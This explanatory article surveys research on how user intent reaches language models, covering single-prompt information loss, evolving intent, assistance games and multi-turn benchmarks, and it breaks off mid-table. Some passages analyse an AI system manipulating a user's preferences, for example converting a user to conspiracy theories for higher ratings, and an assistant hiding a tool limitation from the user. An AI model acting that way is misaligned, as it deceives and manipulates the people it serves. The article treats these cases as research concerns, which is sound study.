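# How a user's intent reaches a language model across conversation, memory, tools and images

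## What a single prompt carries of the user's intent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its reply one fragment at a time. The prompt is the text that a user sends to it. The context is everything the model can draw on while it writes the reply: the prompt and, in many products, earlier messages, stored notes and documents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action until the task is finished. Agents act through tool calls, which are short structured requests that another program carries out. In an example from *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025), the question "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" becomes a call to a weather service with one argument, the location. Without "Pittsburgh", the question still needs the weather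 service, but the model has no location to put in the call.

The missing city is a small case of a general problem. A typed request contains only part of what the user wants, and the rest has to come from somewhere else. The simplest setting in which to study this is one prompt followed by one reply, and *Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) gives a complete formal account of that setting. The paper discloses that Peng, a researcher at Huizhou University, co-founded a company that develops software for writing structured prompts, so Peng has a commercial interest in the theory's recommendation to use them.

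### Four objects and a set of weights

Peng distinguishes four things that people usually conflate when they discuss prompting. Source intent is what the user wants before writing anything, and nobody can observe it directly. The observable proxy is a written list of requirements that stands in for that intent and is precise enough for a judge to score an output against. The prompt is the text the model receives, and the output is what the model produces from that text and its training. Part of the intent can be lost at every step. The list may omit a wish the user never put into words, the prompt may omit an item on the list, and the output may leave out an item in the prompt. In ordinary use, people write a prompt without first writing such a list, which researchers need only as a standard for measurement.

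Peng's account assumes that the source intent exists at the outset and stays fixed throughout the exchange. It also assumes that the proxy breaks down into a finite set of dimensions, such as audience or tone, each weighted by how much it matters to the task, with the weights adding up to one. Peng offers both assumptions as modelling choices, to keep or drop according to how well the predictions hold, and does not claim that an intent has natural parts. Researchers can estimate the weights by removing one dimension at a time from a full prompt and measuring how much worse the output gets.

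For each dimension i, let wᵢ be its weight, and let mᵢ be 1 if the prompt contains the user's value for it and 0 if it does not. The encoding loss is the weighted share of the intent that the prompt leaves out:

encoding loss = 1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ

This is a fact about the prompt alone, before any model has run. Once there is an output, each dimension gets two scores between 0 and 1. Structural recovery, rᵢ, is how far the output fills the slot with anything suitable. Fidelity, fᵢ, is how far it fills the slot with what this user wanted. The weighted sums Σ wᵢrᵢ and Σ wᵢfᵢ give the totals, and one minus the fidelity total is the fidelity loss. (Peng calls this "intent drift", although nothing moves over time in a single exchange.)

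In the paper's example, a user types "Write a competitive analysis for our product." The user has in mind enterprise clients, a business-to-business market, the company's in-house benchmarks and a tone suited to its board, but includes none of this in the prompt. Peng gives no numbers for this example, so the weights here are illustrative.

| Dimension | This user's value | Weight | In the prompt | What the model supplies | Slot filled | Value right |
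|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | enterprise clients | 0.30 | no | general readers | 1 | 0 |
| Market | business-to-business | 0.25 | no | consumer | 1 | 0 |
| Criteria | in-house benchmarks | 0.25 | no | price, features, market share | 1 | 0 |
| Tone | formal, for a board | 0.10 | no | formal | 1 | 1 |
| Document type | competitive analysis | 0.10 | yes | competitive analysis | 1 | 1 |

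The prompt specifies only the document type, so the encoding loss is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Every slot in the output has sensible content, so structural recovery is 1. Fidelity is only 0.2, which makes the fidelity loss 0.8. The document type contributes 0.1 because the user asked for it, and the tone contributes another 0.1 only because business documents are formal by default. Someone who did not know what the user wanted might well give this complete, well-organised report full marks.

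The formula simplifies the situation by counting each dimension as either in the prompt or missing from it, though a phrase like "for our bigger customers" would only about half specify the audience. It also treats the dimensions as independent, which they often are not. If the user adds "for enterprise clients", the formula reduces the encoding loss by 0.3, to 0.6. But a competent model would probably also infer the business-to-business market, so those three words could recover 0.55 of fidelity.

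A part of the user's intent is public if a model can fill in what the user wants from general knowledge, and private if it is specific to this user and the model cannot guess it that way. Whether a part is public or private depends on the task, the model and the rest of the prompt. The market was private in the original request and became more or less public once the audience was known. The in-house benchmarks stay private in almost any prompt that does not state them.

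Sorting real cases is harder. In *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Peng (2026) removed one dimension at a time from complete prompts and counted that dimension as public if the output's fidelity score stayed at 0.7 or above. Peng concedes that this rule is partly circular. Another weakness is that the rule, as written, uses the total score. In the example above, a model could get the tone wrong every time and tone would still count as public, because the other four dimensions are together worth 0.9.

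### The theorem of irreversible intent loss

Peng's main formal result concerns a private value that is missing from the prompt. Call it v, and think of the in-house benchmarks. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The model has only the prompt and what it learned in training, with no earlier turns, no memory and no retrieved documents.
2. The prompt does not contain v.
3. The rest of the prompt and the model's training together give almost no information about v, at the level of detail the user needs.

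Under these conditions no procedure that works from the prompt and the training can do better than put a generic substitute in v's place. The argument uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X and which is zero when the two are unrelated. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, is that no computation on Y can raise this figure. Whatever a program works out from Y tells one no more about X than Y itself did. Write P for the prompt without v, M for what the model learned in training, and g(P, M) for the output. Then:

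I(v; g(P, M)) ≤ I(v; P, M) ≈ 0

The left-hand step is the data processing inequality, and the right-hand step is the third assumption. Since g can be any procedure, the bound still applies to a larger or more capable model working from the same information.

The derivation is correct, and it is very short because the third assumption nearly contains the conclusion. If the prompt and the training contain almost no information about v, then neither does anything computed from them. The same point can be made without information theory. Two users send the same sentence to the same model, one wanting the consumer market and the other the enterprise market. The reply cannot depend on which user sent the sentence, so a reply that suits the first will not suit the second unless it covers both markets.

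The theorem also does not help anyone decide whether a given value is private, which is the hard part in practice. The "≈ 0" stands for too little information to identify v above chance, and the paper does not estimate it for any prompt. Earlier the same year, Peng (2026) had presented the same inequality as an analogy in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, and calling it a theorem adds little content. The theorem does state clearly when loss is unavoidable, and anything that breaks one of its assumptions is a possible remedy. The user can write the value into the prompt, or the system can ask for it, remember it or look it up. "Irreversible" is therefore too strong a word, since one more message can undo the loss.

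Peng goes too far in concluding that such failures lie on the user's side and that no improvement in the model can address them. A better model still cannot read a missing value, but it can detect the omission and reply with a question, or at least state which market it has assumed.

A more informative bound comes from Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. Suppose the user has one of K equally likely tasks in mind, and the tasks differ enough that treating any two of them alike costs at least δ on average. Let B be the most information about the task that can survive both the user's wording and any rewriting inside the system. Fano's inequality, another standard result, then limits how often anyone could identify the right task. The chance of error is at least

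1 − (B + log 2) / log K

whenever that is above zero. Multiplying it by δ, and by the share of all requests that come from this family of tasks, gives a floor under the user's expected loss. With 1,024 possible tasks, log K is 10 bits. If 4 bits get through, the system has the wrong task at least half the time, since 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. If 9 bits get through, the floor disappears. Making the model more capable changes nothing in the formula unless it also raises B.

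This result covers the wide range of prompts that reveal something about the value in question but don't settle everything, where Peng's theorem is of little use. It also rests on an assumption close to its conclusion, namely that no single reading of the prompt serves two different tasks, and B would be hard to estimate for a real assistant. The intuition is still sound. In one of Mguni and colleagues' examples, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale. Everyone within a tenth of the range gives the same number, so a system that sees only the number has to aim for the middle of that interval and will be slightly off for nearly everyone in it.

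The same paper proves a second lower limit on fidelity loss, which does not depend on the prompt's wording. If a system's safety rules exclude the output the user wants, even perfect information about the user's intent does not help. For example, a clinical system with a cap on how strongly it may recommend urgent escalation will understate the risk for the sickest patients, however well they describe their condition. A low fidelity score therefore does not by itself show that the user left something out.

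### How much models fill in

The most useful figures on how much of an ordinary request is public come from outside Peng's programme. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions). They then wrote prompts that contained ten of the requirements and checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an omitted requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. This share was highest for requirements about format, at 70.7 per cent. It was 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, such as a warning about the weather, presumably because they concern cases that a default answer would not cover.

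The 41.1 per cent is probably too high for personal requests. At least one annotator thought each requirement on the list was important for the task in general, so a model could have learned it from other people's requests. The list would not have included something specific to one person, such as their in-house benchmarks.

Public intent is also less stable than Peng implies. The theory allows the public part to grow as models improve, and in Yang and colleagues' data the stronger models did guess somewhat more of the omitted requirements. But when a developer updated a model, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9 per cent of the omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for requirements stated in the prompt. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o between May and August 2024 made it 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A product that relies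 on a good default can therefore lose it when the model is updated, even if the prompt stays the same.

Putting every requirement in the prompt works less well than the encoding-loss formula suggests. The models followed a single requirement 98.7 per cent of the time, but when the prompt contained 19, average accuracy on them fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for the smaller Llama 3.3. In Peng's terms, the encoding loss was close to zero, but a fidelity loss of 15 to 20 per cent remained. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well handle longer lists. Even so, encoding loss depends only on what is in the prompt, so the formula does not account for requirements the model then neglects.

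Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found a gap between a sound answer and the right answer in research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They began with two weeks of logs from three junior researchers, which gave 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 pairs, the final query included information that the first one lacked. This was most often a limit on scope, such as a period or a population (45 per cent), followed by a precise technical term (37 per cent) and a preference about the answer (33 per cent). The sample is small, but the categories gave the team realistic kinds of information to remove from queries.

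The researchers removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks, ran three agents on the full and reduced versions, and scored every answer against the full version. When a query lacked even one key detail, such as a limit on scope or a technical term, the answers met noticeably less of the original need. Where the researchers could check citations, the sources supported the claims about as well as before, so checking citations alone would not have revealed the problem. The agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training, and the agents often went ahead without asking even when they had recognised that something was missing.

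### The 5W3H experiments

Peng's preferred remedy is a form called 5W3H, after the initials of its eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) compared short prompts with completed forms on 60 tasks and three models, for a total of 540 outputs. A language model then scored how well each output served the user's goal, from 1 to 5. Written out as prose, the form raised the average for business tasks from 3.82 to 4.50 but lowered it for travel tasks from 4.80 to 4.53. This fits the theory fairly well, since most people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want roughly the same thing, while a business analysis could mean almost anything. However, the study had no separate record of what the imagined user wanted. For the short prompts, the scoring model had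 to infer the likeliest intent, which is what most users would want and may not be what a particular user wanted.

A second study, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026), extended the comparison to 2,160 outputs in Chinese, English and Japanese. In English, the short prompts scored higher than the hand-written forms, 4.49 to 4.23. The study also had a model expand a single sentence into all eight headings, and these machine-written forms scored about the same as the hand-written ones in every language. Peng presents this as good news for beginners, but by Peng's own theorem it reveals a problem with the measurement. The expanding model saw only one sentence, so any private values it wrote into the form were guesses, and the judge then checked the output against the form that contained those guesses. The score does not measure fidelity, because it comes out the same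 whether the details are the user's or invented.

The third study, with 3,240 outputs, compared 5W3H with two rival templates. They did equally well, at 4.98 each against 4.93, but all the scores were so near the top of the scale that real differences could have been hidden. Any benefit seems to come from spelling things out under some set of headings, and Peng's eight have no demonstrated advantage. The most interesting result is from a small trial in which 50 people did tasks of their own. Their average satisfaction was 3.16 with a one-sentence prompt, 3.66 with the machine-expanded form and 4.04 after they had corrected the form themselves. The correction was the only step where private intent could have entered. But everyone went through the versions in that order, on the same task, and Peng acknowledges that practice may account for part of the rise.

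### What the single-prompt account leaves out

Peng limits the theory to one prompt and one text reply, and says that multi-turn conversation, tool use, and non-text input or output each need a separate formal treatment. The limit matters because five of the theory's assumptions fail once the exchange continues past the first reply.

A user's intent may not be fully formed when they write a prompt. Someone who asks for a competitive analysis may learn from the first draft what a useful one looks like, so the prompt could not have included everything they wanted. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models as shopping assistants for users who form their preferences during the conversation. All the models scored well when they had the full preferences in advance, but none did as well when it had to learn them by talking to the user.

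The account also leaves out the user's replies. In a conversation, the user can correct a misunderstanding just by replying "wrong market", and the model can draw on their common ground, which is what the two have already established. An assistant with memory may also have information from earlier work. If it kept last quarter's analysis, it might already have the in-house benchmarks, or it might have a version the company has since dropped. Encoding loss doesn't account for either possibility because it is based only on the current prompt.

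The output can also be an action. An agent with access to the user's email could write the analysis and also send it to the board. Sending it to the wrong recipient is much harder to undo than a wrong default in a draft, which can be revised. No fidelity score for the document measures whether the user wanted it sent.

Finally, the input may include a photograph, a slide or a spoken remark. Mguni and colleagues point out that such material can carry more information about the task than a typed sentence, but the model still has to compress it into an internal representation of limited size, which can erase differences that matter to the user even though the input contained them.

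## Describing an intent that changes during a conversation

Peng's source intent stays fixed, but in a conversation the user may add to it, change it or drop part of it. Later work therefore replaces the source intent with an intent state: what the user wants at a given turn, and how much of that the user has said so far. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, write it as four items:

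Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ)

At turn t, fₜ is the task and Cₜ is the set of its arguments with their values, such as a city or a diet. Cₜʳᵉᵛ contains the arguments the user has revealed so far. The correct answer is yₜ, which might be a number for a maths problem or a set of tests for a program.

### One request over four turns

The table extends an example from Tack and colleagues. The party size and time in the last row were added to show the details that a new task brings.

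| User's message | Task | Arguments | Revealed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find me a good restaurant in New York" | find a restaurant | New York, vegan | New York | a vegan restaurant in New York |
| "I am vegan" | find a restaurant | New York, vegan | New York, vegan | a vegan restaurant in New York |
| "Make it Brooklyn" | find a restaurant | Brooklyn, vegan | Brooklyn, vegan | a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn |
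| "Now book a table" | book a table | Brooklyn, vegan, party size, time | Brooklyn, vegan | a booking that fits all four |

The second message is a reveal. The user was already vegan when they sent the first message, so the arguments and the correct answer stay the same, and only the assistant's information changes. Suggesting a steakhouse after the first message would already have been wrong, though the assistant lacked the information to avoid it.

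"Make it Brooklyn" is a revision, because it gives a new value to an argument the user had already revealed, and the correct answer changes with it. Brooklyn is part of New York, so the user may only have narrowed the request, in which case some of the restaurants already found could still be suitable. Or the user may have meant Manhattan at first and then changed their mind. The notation doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

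The last message is a task switch. The district and the diet carry over to the booking. The booking also needs a party size and a time, which the user hasn't given yet.

One message can change an intent in several of these ways at once, as in "Actually Brooklyn, and I'm vegan." Tack and colleagues allow for this in their text, but their equations don't quite, because a reveal requires every value to stay the same and a revision requires at least one to change. The simplest fix is to treat such a message as two changes in sequence.

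A more serious gap is that none of the three transitions describes a user withdrawing a requirement. Suppose the user says, "Don't worry about vegan, I'll eat beforehand." The task is still to find a restaurant, but the vegan requirement is gone and no new value replaces it.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme that does cover it. The intent state is a set of goals in plain language, and each edit adds a goal, deletes one, or replaces one with another. The restaurant conversation starts with {find a restaurant, in New York}. The user adds "vegan", replaces "in New York" with "in Brooklyn", and replaces "find a restaurant" with "book a table". If the user then deletes "vegan", the final set is {book a table, in Brooklyn}.

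Deletion should be a separate kind of edit because a withdrawn requirement is easier to miss than a replaced one. An assistant that always uses the latest value for each requirement will correctly change the district from New York to Brooklyn. But it will keep "vegan" indefinitely as a stale requirement, because no later value for the diet replaces it.

The simpler scheme can't represent requirements the user has but hasn't mentioned. It records "vegan" as an addition whether the user has been vegan for years or decided a moment ago. This matters little to an assistant, which can only work from what the user has said, but it matters more to someone judging the assistant, who needs to know whether the steakhouse was wrong when the assistant suggested it or became wrong later.

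### From messages to a belief

An assistant never sees the user's intent directly, so Tack and colleagues describe the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting without full knowledge of the situation. The hidden state is the user's intent, and each message is evidence about it. The assistant takes an action, such as a reply or a tool call, and receives a reward that depends on how well the action suits the intent. The intent may then change before the next message. In principle the assistant receives a reward at every turn, but the tests by Tack and colleagues score only the final turn.

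Since the intent is hidden, the best the assistant can have is a belief over intents, which gives a probability to each intent the user might have. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each message:

new belief in an intent ∝ old belief × probability of this message if the user has that intent

Suppose the assistant is choosing between three districts, and the user says it would be nice to walk over from Prospect Park, which is in Brooklyn. The numbers are illustrative.

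| District | Belief before | Probability of the remark | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| Brooklyn | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.87 |
| Queens | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.275, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The middle column doesn't have to add up to one, because each figure is the probability of the remark given a different intent. Only the ratios between these figures affect the result. The remark is sixteen times as likely from someone who wants Brooklyn as from someone who wants either of the others, which is enough to overturn a two-to-one preference for Manhattan. A belief of 0.87 may be high enough to suggest a restaurant but too low to pay a deposit, so the assistant might check with the user before paying, if the answer is worth the trouble of asking.

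This calculation assumes that the user wanted the same district throughout. If the intent can change between turns, the assistant has to allow for that before it reads the next message. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the user switches district, with the other two equally likely. The probabilities for the three districts then move closer together, to about 0.14, 0.79 and 0.07. Older evidence gradually counts for less, as it should when the user may have changed their mind.

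*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) leaves this step out of its model. The user's intent is fixed at the start, and every message is evidence about that same intent. Under that assumption, "make it Brooklyn" can only mean that the user misspoke earlier or put the request badly. If "Manhattan" and "make it Brooklyn" are equally clear, an assistant that scored them separately could cancel one against the other and return to its initial belief, with Manhattan ahead. A model of the user that takes the earlier messages into account avoids this, because someone who still wanted Manhattan would be unlikely to say "make it Brooklyn".

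The arithmetic is easy with three districts, but nobody can list every intent a user might express in ordinary language. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a few possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation. They considered using the probabilities the model assigns to the user's words, but these often depend on irrelevant details such as typos and the length of the text. An intent the model never proposes gets no probability, however strongly the user's words support it.

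### When the user chooses words with the assistant in mind

The entries in the middle column of the table have no particular source. How likely a remark is depends on how this user talks, and people adjust how they talk to suit their listener. Assistance games account for this by treating the user as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea for a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows and that never changes.

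In the example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects people to act this way would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's, so the person does better by acting slightly against their own preference to influence what the robot infers.

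The same can happen with words. A user who slightly prefers Brooklyn may do better to say "Brooklyn or Manhattan, I don't mind", because an assistant told only "Brooklyn" might ignore an excellent place in Manhattan. The meaning of a message therefore depends on the user's policy, the rule the user follows to choose what to say in each situation. The same words mean something different if that policy takes the listener into account.

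Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much can depend on this. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the first shape, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the second, a block at the side or on top is equally good. The person puts one at the side. A literal robot assumes that the person is simply getting on with the task, so someone building the second shape would have made this move half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape was 0.25, it rises only to

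0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still favours the second shape and builds it. If its initial belief in the first shape is below one third, the person can do nothing at this point to stop it. A pragmatic robot assumes that the person chose the move to be informative. It infers from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top, which only the second shape allows.

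Pragmatic reading is risky with language. People leave things out because they are in a hurry or because the point didn't occur to them, so an assistant that treats every omission as deliberate will read too much into short messages. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge this concern but reply that a pragmatic robot at least responds more to what the person does, which leaves the person more in control. Their proof covers a restricted class of games in which a single move can settle the goal, and few conversations work that way.

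The person and the assistant also have to develop a shared way of communicating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies as though the person and the robot could agree on them in advance, and concede that this is infeasible in practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead has both sides learn their policies over repeated interactions, and proves that they learn faster if they start with a shared code linking the person's actions to the assistant's responses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simplify the problem in a way that suits language models. They fix a model of the user, in practice another language model playing that part, which turns the game into an ordinary decision process with a hidden intent. The assistant can then plan, but the simulated user, unlike real users, doesn't learn how this particular assistant interprets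 things.

All these games assume that the user knows the goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution could therefore have the user simply tell the assistant the goal, leaving nothing to infer. Users of real assistants often can't do that, sometimes because they can't find the words and sometimes because they don't know exactly what they want.

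### When there may be no prior intent to recover

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is too neutral, so the user asks for "a unique tone" but can't say which. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. Only then does the user realise that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. Asking "What tone do you want?" at the start would not have helped, because the user didn't have an answer.

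The booking in the restaurant example is a mild case of the same problem. By the fourth turn, the user wants a table at a particular restaurant that they may never have heard of before the conversation. They want it because the assistant suggested it, so it was not a hidden requirement that the assistant uncovered.

Kim and colleagues model a changing intent as a state that grows during the conversation. At each turn, the user would accept some refinements they haven't thought of yet. For example, a user who knows only that a poem should include an animal may see a draft about a dog and realise that the animal should be a pet. The user can't ask for a refinement before discovering it, but the assistant can bring it up by showing an example or asking about it specifically. An open question such as "What kind of animal?" doesn't help the user discover it.

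This adds a useful distinction to the notation of Tack and colleagues, between an unrevealed requirement, which has a value the user could state if asked, and an unformed one, which has no value yet. The two can look identical in a transcript. If a user sees a photograph and says "somewhere with a garden", they may have wanted a garden from the start or decided on it just then.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers how users discover preferences, not how they construct them. Each simulated user has a fixed tree of preferences, which a language model derives from a finished text or drawing. The user can't state the deeper branches at first, but they exist, so the assistant still has a right answer to find. The model also assumes that users never abandon a preference once they discover it. The stronger objection is that some preferences don't exist until the conversation produces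 them. *Conversations in Space* (2026) summarises research that takes this view of work with language models, in which goals emerge as people write, compare and revise.

If that is right, a belief over intents is hard to interpret. A probability of 0.87 for a restrained tone could be a forecast of what the user will end up wanting, but it can't be the chance that the user already wants one. The forecast would also depend on which drafts the assistant shows, so the assistant would partly be predicting the effects of its own behaviour.

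This exposes a weakness in Kim and colleagues' training reward, which gives the assistant one point for every preference the user discovers. The reward is safe in simulation because the tree is fixed and the assistant can't add to it. With real users, the reward would rise whether the assistant had helped them work out what they wanted or had talked them into something. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when users construct their intents, the assistant has more influence over what those intents become.

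### When a question changes the intent

Even a neutral question can make people reconsider. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, build this into a simulated user. They start with a graph in which each point is a complete task that a program can check, such as buying wide-leg black jeans in size 3X-Large for under $20. The links between points are four kinds of change:

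- refinement adds a requirement, such as faux fur
- relaxation removes one, such as the size
- substitution swaps a value, such as grey for black
- a pivot moves to a different task

When the assistant asks a question that touches on one of the possible changes, the user may reconsider, with a probability that ranges from 10 per cent for an "avoidant" simulated personality to 80 per cent for a "dependent" one. If a change occurs, the program randomly picks one of the kinds of change that the question touched on, and then a new intent of that kind. A question can't cause a pivot. The user has a limited number of opportunities to change their mind, and a change prompted by a question uses one up, so asking more questions doesn't raise the maximum number of changes.

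The user answers the assistant's question according to the old intent, then changes the intent without saying so. If the assistant asks about colour and the user says "black", that answer may already be out of date. This makes the test demanding, but it seems an odd way to model reconsideration, because a person who rethinks after being asked a question would often say so in the answer.

Random selection also means that the assistant can prompt a change but can't influence what the user changes to. Real assistants do influence this. For example, asking "Would you like something with outdoor seating?" makes a new preference for outdoor seating more likely. Every point in the graph is a complete task, so the simulated user always knows exactly what they want, even just after changing their mind. The graph therefore can't represent half-formed wants, the subject of *DiscoverLLM*. The percentages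 are settings for a stress test, and Zhang, Chao and colleagues don't offer them as estimates of how suggestible people are.

### What counts as correct

Tack and colleagues count an answer as correct if it fits the user's intent at the final turn, and the add, delete and replace scheme uses the same rule. The rule makes sense for the move from New York to Brooklyn, because the user changed their mind for their own reasons and would see no point in holding the assistant to the earlier request.

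*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the rule is much less obvious. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her latest instruction is clear, but she gave the earlier one for exactly this situation. Calling the earlier instruction stale would assume that the later one should override it, which is the question at issue.

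Their formal model is a decision process in which the user's preferences can change and the assistant's actions can influence them. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of behaving is best under every set of preferences the user could come to have. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this now and rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure will always act to convert him.

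Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he already believes the theories, the same rule has the system keep feeding them to him, even though he would be glad to have stopped believing them once he had. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system may do nothing at all in many situations. They add that the mathematics alone can't settle which preferences should count, because the same numbers can also describe a situation where the influence seems welcome. Education, for instance, also changes what people want, and they are often glad of it afterwards.

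An assistant can affect what its user wants without doing anything wrong. The essay writer needed to see drafts, and any draft would have had some influence. Influence looks most like a fault when the user would have objected to it beforehand, or when the assistant steers the user towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Neither test is complete. People sometimes object beforehand to changes they later value, though they may approve of a change only because it altered their preferences.

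For an everyday request, the first question is often easy to answer, provided there is a record of how the preference arose. Few people would object if the user switched to Brooklyn because the assistant accurately said it had more vegan restaurants. Now suppose the assistant showed only Brooklyn restaurants because its booking tool didn't work anywhere else, and didn't tell the user. In both cases the user ends up with the same intent state and the same table, and a score based on the final intent would be perfect.

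## Following a request that is revealed, revised or replaced

Once researchers have written down a user's intent state for each turn, they can check whether an assistant's answer fits what the user wants by the end of the conversation. Most take a problem with a known answer, spread it over several messages, and compare a model's score with its score when the whole problem is in one message. Models usually score lower when the problem is spread out, in some tests by a few points and in others by more than half. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether better models will remove the difference.

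### One instruction in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, started this line of work with the simplest case, in which the intent never changes and the user only reveals it bit by bit. They cut full instructions into pieces and had a simulated user give the assistant at most one piece per turn. One example is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, in five pieces:

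1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece of the request, the answer seems to be three hours. With the fifth piece, that answer is wrong because eight snowballs melt every hour. Jay gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. An assistant that has already answered must discard its answer and recalculate.

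The team prepared 600 instructions of this kind for six tasks: writing code, querying a database, making tool calls, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and ran every conversation ten times. When the instruction came in pieces, all 15 did worse on nearly every task, with an average relative drop of 39 per cent. On database queries, GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 per cent.

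Cutting up an instruction also changes its wording, which could have lowered the scores by itself. To test this, the researchers gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The models scored 95.1 per cent as high as they did with the original instructions. Rewording therefore explains little of the drop, most of which comes from spreading the pieces over several turns.

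The scoring was generous to the split conversations because the assistant could answer at every turn and its best answer counted. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiment probably understates the problem for this reason, and because their simulated user always supplies everything the task needs. However, few people give their requirements in such small pieces. A follow-up with two models found a large drop even when the requirements were split into only two pieces, though it used unusually complex instructions.

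Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to lower reliability and much less to lower aptitude. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent.

These definitions partly explain the result. Four of the six tasks are marked simply right or wrong, and on those, two successes in ten runs are enough for a full aptitude score. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs from a single message but in only two from the pieces, its aptitude score stays the same and the whole drop counts as unreliability. The models could evidently still solve many of the problems, but a user who has only one conversation may get a run that fails.

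Reducing the randomness in the model's word choice did little to make the split conversations more reliable, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points on full instructions but stayed at around 30 in the split conversations.

The transcripts suggest how this happens. The models guessed at missing details and proposed full solutions too early, then patched those solutions as new pieces arrived. Their answers grew longer, and they relied less on the middle of the conversation than on the first and last messages. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

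The drop is sometimes smaller. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split factual questions across several messages to assistants that search a collection of documents before answering. Over 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, answer quality fell by 11.7 per cent on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3 per cent when it used only the latest. For some search methods, much of the loss came from rewording the question, before it was spread over several turns. A short factual answer is easier to replace than a program, so the smaller drop fits a conjecture by Laban and colleagues, who expect the most damage when a model has to produce something substantial and each new piece of the request changes the whole solution.

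### When the user changes the request

Users also correct themselves and move on to other tasks. Testing how models handle this is harder, because every conversation needs a correct answer at the end. Tack and colleagues took problems from an existing benchmark, made each one the user's final request and invented a history leading up to it. For a revision, a language model supplied a wrong value for the user to give first and correct later. For a task switch, it supplied an earlier task that shared some details with the final one. Every conversation ends at the original problem, so the benchmark's own checker can mark the last answer.

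The main test put nine models through two reveals, two revisions and two task switches, in seven user messages. The table gives GPT 5.5's results in this test and in shorter conversations that contained only one kind of change.

| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
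| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
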